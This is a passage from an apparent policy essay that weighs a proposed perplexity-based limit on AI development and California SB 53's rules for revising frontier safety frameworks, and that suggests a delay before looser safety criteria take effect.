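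The proposal's main attraction is that a limit on perplexity could make developers stop before they knew which dangers to look for, while a capability threshold requires someone to imagine a danger and design a test for it. But the limit doesn't correspond to any particular harm. Perplexity also doesn't capture improvements from reasoning in steps, so a developer could stay within the limit while its models became much more capable. And nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could achieve, so small improvements near that floor might bring large gains in ability.

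Measurement would have to be very precise, because the range from 0.70 to 0.68 covers about one percentage point in the typical probability, and companies use different test texts and training data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes someone at METR who is unsure that perplexity is the right basis for pacing development but thinks it is much better than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

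The proposal would do well on the tests if developers adopted it, because they would have to agree on the evidence for going further before anyone reached the limit. But Pachocki left out the most important parts. He gave no initial limit or starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that he didn't specify how to measure the milestone or who would verify it. Companies could agree to relax a limit they had set together, so someone outside the agreement would need to judge whether they had met the milestone.

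### What California requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The framework must also describe how the developer handles updates, including any criteria that trigger them.

These rules make secret revisions unlawful and give critics an explanation to examine. But the law doesn't require anyone to approve a change or find the justification convincing. A developer could loosen a criterion, release a model under the new wording the next day, and publish its reasons four weeks later. The fines for violating a published framework may encourage developers to loosen criteria, because a developer that expects to miss a criterion can avoid a violation by changing it first.

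The law may also not cover the best-known promises. OpenAI addresses its legal duties in a separate Frontier Governance Framework, and Anthropic does the same in its Frontier Compliance Framework. A change to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy might therefore not count as a change to the document the law covers, unless the company changed both documents.

Kydland and Prescott's idea of a delay would address the timing problem. A developer could apply stricter criteria immediately but apply looser ones only to models whose testing began after it published the change. The delay would sometimes keep a mistaken restriction in place for one more model, but for AI releases that is a much smaller loss than lifting heavy safeguards from a dangerous model.
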